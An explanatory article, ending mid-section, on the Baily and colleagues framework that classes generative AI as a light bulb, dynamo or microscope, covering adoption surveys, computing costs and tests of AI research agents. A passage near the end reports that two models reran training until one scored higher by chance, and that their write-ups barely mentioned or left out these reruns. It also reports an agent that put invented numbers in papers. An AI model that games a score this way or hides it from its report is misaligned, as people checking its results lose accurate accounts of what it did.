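# Light bulb, dynamo or microscope: the Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto framework for generative AI and economic growth

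## What do the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope stand for?

Generative AI produces text, computer code, images and other material from patterns in its training data. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have disagreed about how much generative AI will raise productivity, roughly what an economy produces per hour of work. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) address this question by asking what kind of invention generative AI is. In their scheme, a light bulb raises productivity once. A dynamo, which generates electric current, keeps raising it by prompting further inventions. A microscope raises it by making research more efficient. They conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, and they expect the gains to take a long time.

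Martin Neil Baily and Aidan Kane work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. David Byrne and Paul Soto are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank. All four wrote the paper in their own names, not on behalf of their employers.

Economists usually answer questions about productivity with numbers, but in 2025 there was little data from which to estimate generative AI's effect. Baily and colleagues list five field studies. In one, call-centre staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant; in another, programmers using the coding tool GitHub Copilot finished their tasks almost 56% faster. Such results cover single tasks, and the effect on a national economy also depends on how many firms adopt the technology and what they change when they do. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, more than 80% of firms using generative AI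 reported no tangible effect on their overall earnings. Baily and colleagues call the quantitative evidence "green shoots" and turn to history instead. Past inventions of the same class have typically affected productivity in a similar pattern over time, so classifying a new invention indicates the pattern its effect is likely to follow, but not how large the effect will be.

The work exists in several versions, all of which use the same three classes. Baily and colleagues posted the first on arXiv in May 2025, and the Federal Reserve Board issued a revision as staff paper 2025-053 that July. Brookings published *Generative AI at the crossroads* as a working paper of its Center on Regulation and Markets, with the main text dated 11 September 2025. Two shorter articles by Baily, Byrne and colleagues came out in 2026. *Generative AI* restates the argument in five pages of *AEA Papers and Proceedings*,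 and *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* updates it for the peer-reviewed *International Productivity Monitor*.

### Levels and growth rates

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers get more equipment. For example, a bakery that buys a second oven for each baker will produce more loaves per hour worked. It can also rise because the same bakers find a better way to bake with the same ovens. Economists measure the second kind of gain as total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not account for. Baily and colleagues quote the economist Moses Abramovitz, who in 1956 called this residual "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

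The framework depends on a further distinction, between level effects and growth effects. A level effect is a permanent rise in productivity that lifts its growth rate only while the rise is under way. A growth effect is a lasting rise in productivity's growth rate. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, a single invention has a level effect. Growth speeds up while the invention is being adopted and then returns to its old rate, but output per hour stays permanently higher than it would have been.

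### The light bulb

Once inventors had found suitable filaments, cheap incandescent bulbs spread gradually through workplaces. People could see their work better and were less likely to have accidents, so they produced more per hour. The potential gain was considerable because nearly every job needs light, but it was limited. After every workplace that could use bulbs had them, bulbs stopped contributing directly to growth, although the workplaces kept the benefit.

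In their first version, Baily and colleagues used the light bulb to stand for a "labor-saving" innovation whose benefit stops growing once it is fully adopted; by 2026 they were writing of "discrete innovations". The image refers to lighting in workplaces rather than to consumer goods. The innovation need not be small, because a very widely used one can have a large level effect and still be a light bulb. Real bulbs fit the class imperfectly. The authors concede in a footnote that the demand for electricity from lighting led to central power stations, which was a sizeable knock-on effect.

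Suppose an invention raises output per hour by 6%, and the gain arrives evenly over 20 years. It adds about 0.29 percentage points a year to productivity growth during that time, and nothing afterwards. If firms adopt it over ten years instead, it adds about 0.58 points a year, while adoption over forty years adds about 0.15, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the data. Productivity eventually reaches the same level in each case. This is why Baily and colleagues can expect a "noteworthy" contribution to the level of labour productivity while being unsure about its growth rate.

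### The dynamo

A nineteenth-century factory typically took its power from one prime mover, such as a steam engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. A dynamo converts the engine's motion into electrical energy, which wires carry across the building to a motor that turns it back into motion. This wastes less energy than belts do, except in very simple layouts, so factory owners made a first gain, of the light bulb kind, just by switching systems. They gained further by moving to less centralised factory designs, which wires made possible because machines no longer had to stand where a belt could reach them.

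Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the shift from shafts and belts to motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. He found that electricity reduced the energy that machinery consumed, but that the greater output from each unit of capital and labour was more important. This ranking of the two gains fits the framework well. The shift took half a century, even though the technology's advantages look obvious in hindsight.

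The comparison between electricity and information technology comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he treated the two machines as "general purpose engines" and used the dynamo to explain why rapid innovation in computing had coincided with disappointing productivity figures. Economists now speak of general-purpose technologies, or GPTs, an abbreviation that means something else in the names of OpenAI's models. Baily and colleagues apply three tests for a general-purpose technology, which they credit in their 2026 articles to *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar.

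The technology must first be widely adopted, because breadth of use limits how much any invention can affect national productivity. It must also prompt its users to develop new products, processes and forms of organisation, which is knock-on innovation. Computers led to office software and cash machines, reliable electricity led to electric arc furnaces that melt scrap steel, and the three-masted sailing ship led to the joint-stock company, which merchants used to finance long voyages. Finally, the technology must keep improving. Baily and colleagues count this core innovation only when users can accomplish more for the same cost, so a machine that does twice as much at twice the price does not raise productivity. Their example is the semiconductor chip, whose falling cost made computing worthwhile first in factories and offices and eventually in cheap toys. Each fall in cost makes new uses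 worthwhile, which leads to further adoption.

The cycle may not run at full speed. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, explain why, drawing on earlier work by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. When one industry finds a new use for a general-purpose technology, it enlarges the market for the core technology and encourages its makers to improve it, which helps every other industry too. The first industry can rarely charge for that help, so it invests less than would be best for the whole economy, and so does everyone else.

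Baily and colleagues describe the dynamo's longer effect on growth as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. In an invented example, three waves begin ten years apart, each worth 6% and lasting 20 years. First motors replace belts, then firms redesign their factories, and then cheaper motors reach trades that could not afford them before.

| | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 | Years 31–40 | Years 41–50 |
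|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave (points a year) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second wave | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Third wave | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Total added to growth | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Productivity above its old path at the end of the period | 3% | 9% | 16% | 19% | 19% |

*Illustrative figures, not estimates for any real technology.*

For four decades the economy grows faster than it otherwise would, and at the end productivity is about 19% higher. This gain is a sum of level effects, so the faster growth ends when the waves do, though someone living through the middle of the period might well mistake it for a growth effect.

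The first column matters most for judging a new technology. During its first ten years the dynamo adds exactly as much as the light bulb, so even perfect early productivity statistics would not be enough to tell the two apart. They differ only in the later waves, which depend on inventions that nobody has made yet. This is a good reason to look at what a technology prompts people to do, as the three tests require, but it also means that any early verdict is partly a forecast.

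### The microscope

An invention of a method of invention makes research and development itself more efficient. The compound microscope, which Baily and colleagues date to 1620, produced no goods, but it let investigators see things invisible to the naked eye. Baily and colleagues sort research tools into four kinds. Tools of observation include the microscope, the telescope and the DNA sequencer. Tools of analysis include the mainframe, the personal computer and machine learning, the older branch of AI in which programs learn to classify and predict from data. Tools of communication include the printing press and the internet protocol. The fourth kind, organisation, consists of institutions such as the scientific society, the corporate laboratory, the government laboratory, and "big science" on the scale of Oak Ridge in 1961. The list and its dates rest on the authors' own judgement.

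The promised benefit of a microscope differs from that of a dynamo. Baily and colleagues argue that if each hour and dollar of research yields more usable ideas, productivity growth rises for a sustained period without depending on one particular chain of applications. In the example, if a research tool raised annual productivity growth by 0.29 percentage points indefinitely, productivity would be 19% above its old path after sixty years. This gain would come more slowly than the one from the three waves, but the gap would keep widening. Whether better tools can raise growth permanently depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find, which cannot be determined from the microscope analogy.

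The phrase "the invention of the method of invention" comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used it in *The Nineteenth Century*, a chapter of *Science and the Modern World* (1925), to name that century's greatest invention. He meant a way of working, which is broader than any instrument. He pointed out that a scientific idea is not yet a product and that turning it into one takes a long period of imaginative design. In the nineteenth century, people learned to do this deliberately, by "disciplined attack upon one difficulty after another". He gave most of the credit to German technological schools and universities, which trained professionals and so no longer had to wait for the occasional genius. Of the four kinds of research tool, organisation is the closest to what he meant.

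The economist Zvi Griliches gave the idea a concrete case in hybrid corn. Farm scientists had concentrated on better ways of self-fertilising corn plants. Double-cross hybridisation, which combines several inbred lines in two rounds of crossing, gave breeders a general procedure for producing new varieties suited to different localities, and Cockburn and colleagues quote Griliches's description of it as "the invention of a method of inventing". The same research also contains the light bulb. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid seed in American states and farming districts, each curve with its own starting date, slope and ceiling. Within a single district, then, hybrid seed behaved like a light bulb, and adoption levelled off. The breeding method behaved like a microscope, because breeders could use it again for the next district. (The S-shape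 also means that a real adoption wave adds little to growth at first, most in the middle and little at the end, where the example above assumes an even 0.29 points.)

### Where the classes overlap

The same object can fall into more than one class, depending on who uses it. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of the optical lens, which brought a direct economic benefit in spectacles and opened whole fields of inquiry in microscopes and telescopes. They also show that breadth of application and usefulness in research are separate properties. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for laboratory work, changed how biomedical researchers operate but has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace, so it is a method of invention but not a general-purpose technology. Digital computing has been both a method of invention and a general-purpose technology.

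The lists in Baily and colleagues overlap in the same way. Printing, computers and the internet appear among both their general-purpose technologies and their research tools, so they can place generative AI in both categories without contradiction. Cockburn and colleagues had already argued that deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, might be both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention, though they saw little potential for robotics to change how people innovate. Since researchers had machine learning before ChatGPT, Baily and colleagues focus on the narrower question of what generative AI adds to it.

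When a technology belongs to two classes, its growth effects under each cannot simply be added together. If a drug company uses AI to find a compound, the compound is both a knock-on innovation and an output of more efficient research, so a forecaster who credited it under both headings would count it twice. Cockburn and colleagues described the dynamics of technologies in both classes as "poorly understood", and the three images do not explain them.

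## Is generative AI spreading and improving as the dynamo did?

In 2025, Baily and colleagues thought generative AI passed the test of core innovation most clearly. Of their three tests, they found wide adoption the "most difficult" to argue. Adoption has grown since then, but by less than the best-known figures suggest.

### How many firms use it?

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In mid-2025, about 9% said they used it, whereas McKinsey had reported 72% the year before. Baily and colleagues argue that the two figures are compatible because the surveys cover different firms and ask different questions. The Census Bureau uses a representative sample of 200,000 firms, very few of them large corporations. McKinsey uses a convenience sample dominated by large corporations and does not weight the answers to match the real mix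 of firms. The Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". McKinsey asked about use in at least one business function, which includes marketing and sales, the most common use among its respondents.

Firm size matters because a count of firms mostly reflects small ones, while most jobs are at large ones. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the 95% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees account for about 27% of jobs, while the 0.9% with 250 or more account for 56%.

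Still, firm size probably explains less of the gap than Baily and colleagues suggest. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, put the share at 78% in November 2025. That figure is also weighted by employment, yet it is 46 points higher. Allen thinks differences in sampling matter most, but he also suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

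By 2026 Baily and colleagues were citing adoption rates of 17% from the Census Bureau and 88% from McKinsey. The rise from the earlier 9% to 17% mostly reflects a change in the Census Bureau's survey question, not a near doubling of adoption within a year. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The share had reached about 10% under the old wording and jumped immediately to 17% under the new one. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) explains that firms were now reporting uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed.

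The new wording may still miss much of firms' AI use. Among European firms, the share using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. If that ratio held in America, the 7% of firms using AI in production in early 2025 would imply 34% using it for any purpose, twice what the new question found. The St. Louis Fed economists point out that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind respondents of uses that a single general question would not.

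Growth can only be measured between answers to the same question. On the old question, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*) to about 10% two years later. In the second of those years it rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%. On the new question, the Census figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a gain of 7.3 points in under eleven months. Use rose more among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that it went from around 30% in February to around 40% in October among firms with at least 250 employees. An executive order then led the Census Bureau to change the wording again, and since 19 October it has asked about "Super Intelligence". The first two results with this wording, 24.2% and 25.0%,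 are close to the last result with the previous one.

| Survey or data | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, first wording | Late 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, second wording | October 2026 | Firms using AI in any function | 24.6% |
| Census supplement (Bonney and colleagues) | November 2025 – January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
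| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |
| McKinsey | May – June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation uses AI in any function | nearly 90% |

The last row comes from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which notes that 36% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Payment records also show rapid but uneven uptake. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, but the data cover customers of the payments company Ramp, who are not representative of American firms.

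All these figures count users, however little they use AI. By that standard, a belt-driven factory with one electric lamp would have counted as electrified. Measures of how much people use AI are much lower. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from the end of 2025 in which half of US workers had used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week. People in most lines of work have tried generative AI, but programming is the main place where firms have begun to depend on it as they came to depend on electric motors.

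### What have its users invented?

Baily and colleagues found the case for knock-on innovation somewhat stronger than the case for adoption, and their best examples are products such as ChatGPT. Before its release in late 2022, people used OpenAI's models through their own programs or a website for developers. ChatGPT's chat window made the same technology available to everyone else. "Copilots" then added the models to software that people already used, such as Microsoft's office programs.

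A coding copilot suggests lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject. With a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the programmer hands over a whole job, such as finding a bug, and the agent reads the files, changes them and runs the tests. This changes how the work is divided, so it is more like redesigning the factory than fitting a better drive belt.

Robots need a different kind of interface. A multimodal model can take camera images, sensor readings and a written instruction, and return the rotation and torque for each joint. Nvidia sells a development kit that connects such models to robots and helps with problems like mapping a room while tracking the robot's position in it. Baily and colleagues present this as an advance in what engineers can build, but give no figures for its effect on output.

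The technology's suppliers invented most of these products, which weakens them as evidence. OpenAI made ChatGPT, Anthropic made Claude Code and Nvidia made the robot kit. The dynamo's larger gains came when its customers, the factory owners, rearranged their buildings. AI's customers need interfaces before they can make similar changes, just as factory owners needed wiring and motors, but the interfaces do not show that such changes are happening.

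Evidence on the reorganisation of firms is thinner, and Baily and colleagues interpret it better in their 2026 article than in their 2025 paper. In 2025 they listed teams drawn from several departments, shared company-wide data and better-run supply chains among the innovations that AI had prompted. Their source was a 2020 book, which predates ChatGPT. In 2026 they place the same material among the headwinds, as an example of what earlier AI systems required, and say it is an open question whether firms will make the changes that generative AI needs.

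Machine learning offers a discouraging precedent. Baily and colleagues draw on Timothy Bresnahan's finding that its early users were mostly firms that had been digital from the start, such as Amazon and Google. They could replace existing software with it without reorganising much. Other firms began to catch up in about 2018, nearly ten years later. The obstacles can be specific to a trade. In radiology, doctors struggled to judge how far to trust an AI diagnosis, so doctors and AI together performed disappointingly. Hospitals often could not justify buying AI on financial grounds alone.

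Firms' reports of their own AI use are consistent with this. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of the firms using AI applied it to help workers with existing tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs. They also found that firms that had integrated AI more broadly tended to perform better. This could mean integration improves performance, or that well-run firms integrate AI sooner.

### Does it do more for the same money?

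AI researchers use curves called scaling laws to relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million adjustable parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, and much of their improvement came from moving along such a curve. Baily and colleagues count as improvement only shifts of the curve, which occur when the same resources produce a better model.

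Progress is still remarkable by that standard. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, and the pace seems to have held. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, cites a newer estimate that algorithmic improvements make models three times more efficient each year.

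Hardware has also become cheaper, but more slowly. Baily and colleagues compare two Nvidia graphics cards. The GeForce 8800 GT cost $349 in 2007 and performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second (teraflops), while the RTX 4060 cost $299 in 2024 and performed 15.1 trillion. The price per teraflop fell from $1,163 to $20, halving roughly every three years. They put the fall at 24% a year, which is a logarithmic rate (the natural logarithm of the price ratio, divided by 17 years). The equivalent compound rate is about 21% a year.

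Both cards were made for gamers, so the comparison gives little direct evidence of what data centres pay. Prices of the most advanced chips have risen steeply, though by less than their performance. But teraflops leave out some of the progress, because newer chips contain circuits designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI models rely on. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell design produces about four times as much text per second as its predecessor for similar power.

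Running costs may matter more to adoption than training costs do. An agent works through many steps and reprocesses much of the same text at each one, so a long job can be expensive even when each step is cheap. Some recent models also reason at length before answering, which uses more computation to produce a better answer. This is again progress along the curve, and it raises productivity only if the better answer is worth the extra cost.

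A falling cost of computation also does not guarantee falling prices in the short run. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that software has become more expensive too, perhaps partly because of added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise overall US inflation. Price falls are also less assured in the longer run, because shrinking the features on a chip, the old source of cheaper chips, has slowed. Manufacturers shrank them by about 30% with each generation until 2003, and have done so much more slowly since. Even so, generative AI has its best claim to resemble the dynamo on the test of core innovation.

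### Why are the gains likely to be slow?

A firm that buys a general-purpose technology usually also has to retrain people, reorganise its records and redesign the work, which economists call complementary investment. Staff spend paid hours on these changes before they produce anything to sell, so measured productivity can stagnate or even fall before it rises.

This took half a century with electric motors in factories, and computers were no faster. By the end of the 1940s engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design, and the cost of computing had begun its long fall. Baily and colleagues point out that the surge in productivity came some fifty years later. The delay came despite early enthusiasm. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, who had seen most of the few computers then in existence, predicted automatic translators, typists and stenographers, and even control of the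 weather. A writer in 1960 was more cautious, because introducing a computer meant changing a firm's whole system for handling data, which he said was "of almost unimaginable complexity".

There are reasons to expect AI to spread faster than the dynamo did. It runs over networks and on devices that firms already own, people can instruct it in ordinary language, and software companies are building it into programs their customers use every day. These advantages shorten the first stage, in which people get access to the tool, and help explain why half of workers have tried it so soon. They shorten the later stages less. A hospital that wants AI to handle its paperwork still has to decide who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes, and it may also have to satisfy a regulator.

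Slow adoption is a problem for the companies supplying AI, which must build data centres and power plants before they know how much customers will use them. Baily and colleagues compare this with the British railway boom of the 1840s, which ended in a bust, and with optical fibre around 2000, when telecommunications companies laid cable for traffic that had not yet arrived. In late 2002, according to one consultancy's estimate, only 10% of the long-distance fibres in Europe and North America carried any signal, and only 10% of the wavelengths in those fibres were in use, so about 1% of the potential capacity was working. Creditors were soon trying to sell unused networks for a tiny fraction of their cost, and the overbuilding contributed substantially to the downturn of 2001.

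Rapid core innovation makes such mistakes more likely. If engineers learn to deliver the same service with a third of the equipment, a data centre can be too big even when the forecast of demand was right. Investors saw this risk in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best available. DeepSeek reported having trained it for under $6 million, though that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Lower costs may also attract enough new users to take up the spare capacity, so the risk is building too early as much as building too much. Overbuilding would leave the technology just as useful, but a bust could delay the complementary investment on which its gains depend.

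### What do the productivity figures show so far?

US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the pickup came from things that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far. They note that most firms still use generative AI lightly or not at all. Economists at the St. Louis Fed are a little more hopeful and see early signs of an effect in the information sector. One would expect to see an effect there first, because the sector includes software and programmers have adopted AI quickly.

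Executives' reports match the national figures. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year. That would be a sizeable gain, but it is only a forecast, and few of the executives had seen any effect so far.

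Small effects four years after ChatGPT are little evidence against generative AI being like the dynamo, which would also have shown little effect at that age, and they are no evidence for it. Carollo and colleagues still think large and persistent effects are likely, because AI appears to pass all three tests. They rely on Baily and colleagues for that argument and thank their colleague Byrne for his comments, so they do not independently confirm the framework.

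The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey is more sceptical and argues that AI will not match the computer boom. One of the headwinds that Baily and colleagues list supports him. Recent productivity growth already includes the contribution of earlier digital technology, such as machine learning at Amazon and Facebook. If that contribution is fading, generative AI must replace it before it can raise growth, and may only continue the digital revolution. Unchanged productivity growth would fall short of a boom, but it would not prove AI useless, since growth might have been lower without it.

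The best reply to Frey is that computers also looked disappointing for decades, so someone judging them in the 1970s by the kind of evidence we now have on AI would have dismissed them. AI models are also getting cheaper as well as better, and coding agents show that at least one occupation can change its methods quickly. But computing costs fell steadily for about fifty years before the boom, so cheap and rapidly improving technology was not enough to produce one. Frey could well be right about the next ten years but wrong about the next forty. Much depends on whether hospitals, banks and manufacturers reorganise their work around AI, as software companies have begun to do, and there is little sign of that yet.

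## Does generative AI make research itself more productive?

Banks and hospitals may take decades to reorganise around AI, but growth could rise sooner if AI helped the comparatively few people who do research find more usable ideas for the same money. Baily and colleagues see "a strong case" that generative AI does this, which would make it, like the microscope, an invention of a method of invention. To qualify, it has to improve on the machine learning that researchers were already using to adjust the magnets that hold plasma in a fusion reactor and to predict the properties of new alloys.

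### What can researchers do with it?

Baily and colleagues look for contributions to observation, analysis, organisation and communication, the four kinds of research tool in their scheme.

Telescopes and cameras produce flawed images. Older software repairs a damaged patch as if nature changed smoothly across it. A generative model fills the patch using patterns in its training data, which usually gives a result closer to the real object, such as a remote galaxy seen through an imperfect lens. Researchers can fill gaps in datasets in the same way. The comparison with the microscope is a little strained here, because the microscope let people see things nobody had seen before, and a generative model is least reliable when the object is unlike anything in its training data.

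The main example for analysis is text. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan recovered historical prejudices from word patterns in large collections of writing. Social scientists now widely use language models to measure the sentiment of documents, which older programs did much less well. But the 2017 study predates ChatGPT by five years, and Baily and colleagues concede that the strictly generative step is reporting a sentiment to the user, not recognising it.

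The organisational example is the digital twin, a computer model of a physical thing or process that researchers can experiment on. A good one could let a small team do work that used to need a large laboratory. In toxicology, generative models may offer an alternative to some animal testing. Digital twins could be the most valuable of the four uses because they would replace slow and expensive physical work, but Baily and colleagues call the applications "emerging" and give no figures for the time or money saved.

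Finally, a chatbot can draft literature reviews, grant applications and slides. Baily and colleagues leave open whether this saves any time once the scientist has checked and corrected the draft. Using AI to write may also take up other people's time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second review would have turned down about half of the accepted papers. If AI helps scientists write more papers, already overstretched reviewers will find it harder to identify the good ones.

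### Do patents, prompts and earnings calls show an effect?

Baily and colleagues use three indicators to show that researchers are taking up generative AI. One is the US Patent and Trademark Office's index of AI-related patents, which began rising in 2018 and has stayed 50% above its earlier level since 2019. Patents in the fields closest to generative AI, such as language and vision, rose more. Baily and colleagues connect the rise with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017.

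The timing does not fit very well. Patent applications usually take about two years to examine, so inventors probably filed many of the patents issued in 2018 before they could have read about the Transformer. The index also levelled off three years before ChatGPT was released. A larger problem is that the index mostly counts research on AI rather than research done with it. A chemist who finds a better catalyst with a chatbot's help can patent it without mentioning AI, while a patent on a speech recogniser raises the index even if it makes no one's research more productive.

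The evidence on prompts comes from Anthropic, which sorted millions of conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved. Scientists account for 6.4% of prompts but 0.9% of jobs, a ratio of 7.1. The ratio is 10.9 for computing occupations and 2.6 for architects and engineers. These shares of prompts are estimated from tasks, not from users' actual jobs. Anthropic matched the conversations to tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and the calculation then divides each task equally among all the occupations that perform it. A student who wants help with a chemistry problem may therefore count partly as a chemist.

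Tasks that Baily and colleagues class as scientific discovery make up only 0.9% of all prompts. Nearly half of these prompts fall under one broad task, the logical analysis of "business, scientific, engineering, and other technical problems", which would also cover a good deal of ordinary office work. Designing research projects accounts for 4.5% of the scientific discovery prompts, or about one in 2,500 of all prompts. Scientists probably get more help than this suggests, because a biologist's request that Claude fix a data-analysis program counts as programming. Even a perfect count would only measure how much researchers use Claude, so it couldn't show whether they discover more with it.

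Earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors, are even weaker evidence. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have used an AI term within ten words of a term such as "research" or "discover". Baily and colleagues quote two of them. The publisher Wiley was announcing a research product, databases of chemical compounds that it had expanded with AI. An executive at Cadence, which makes software for designing electronics, was predicting that AI in biology might take "maybe 5 years plus". Investors were also eager to hear about AI, so executives had a reason to mention it whether or not it was helping their research.

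Early drafts of the work also cited what seemed to be a direct measurement of research efficiency, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that purported to show that generative AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. His university and prominent researchers in the field then questioned its veracity. Baily and colleagues dropped it and explained why in a footnote, adding that "credible empirical evidence" on research efficiency would be a timely contribution.

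They were right to drop it, but doing so weakened their case more than their conclusion suggests. Little of their remaining evidence concerned how much research anyone produced per hour or per dollar. In their 2026 article, Baily and colleagues say there is "substantial suggestive evidence" that generative AI has improved research performance, but they support this with the same three indicators.

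### Can AI do the research by itself?

The 2025 paper still includes one striking cost figure, for a research agent, a program that carries out a whole study. The company Sakana built an agent called The AI Scientist, which thinks of a question, runs experiments and writes up the results. Its developers reported that it could produce publishable papers for as little as $15 each. Baily and colleagues also cite an outside test by Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart, in which coding errors stopped five of twelve experiments and others gave flawed or misleading results. The agent presented well-known techniques as new, typically cited five works per paper, and included invented numbers in some papers. The time scientists spend finding such errors would add to the $15 cost.

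Agents have improved a great deal since then, and Kirgis and colleagues tested them under much harder conditions. They gave agents the research questions from two papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and an additional budget for experiments. Scientists who had written the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

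The engineering was no longer a problem. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from hypotheses much like the human authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, as they needed to, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

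Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that AI had written what they were grading and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

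The research group Epoch AI set a task with a numerical score, which ought to suit AI better. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its technique slowing down training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

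Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This matters for research efficiency because checking a result is part of the work of producing it. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, apparently because it had memorised the human method from its training data. It still did not match the original, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

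Most researchers use AI as an assistant, so the relevant measure for them is what a person and a model achieve together. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot in which it randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on the same task, making a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from a change of model, but the pilot covered a single task and had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much AI as a whole contributes.

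The AI companies report larger changes in their own laboratories. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic estimates that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, with Claude handling the incremental work between major advances. AI output per researcher at OpenAI has more than doubled with GPT-5.6, which again measures use. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its staff several weeks.

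These claims come from companies describing their own products, but tools this good at engineering are probably saving their engineers time. METR (2026) concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make it possible to fully automate AI research, and Anthropic said the same month that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. AI research is also unusually well suited to these tools because its experiments run on computers.

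### Does AI have to understand what it studies?

AI has had its clearest successes in mathematics, where it has settled questions that people had worked on for decades. The Decoder describes an example from statistics, in which a professor at the University of Pennsylvania used GPT-5.6 Sol to resolve one of the most important open questions in his field. The question was about a method that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 for limiting the share of false positives among reported findings. Such a method is useful to geneticists, who test thousands of hypotheses at once when they scan the genome for disease-linked genes, because some false ones will look true by chance.

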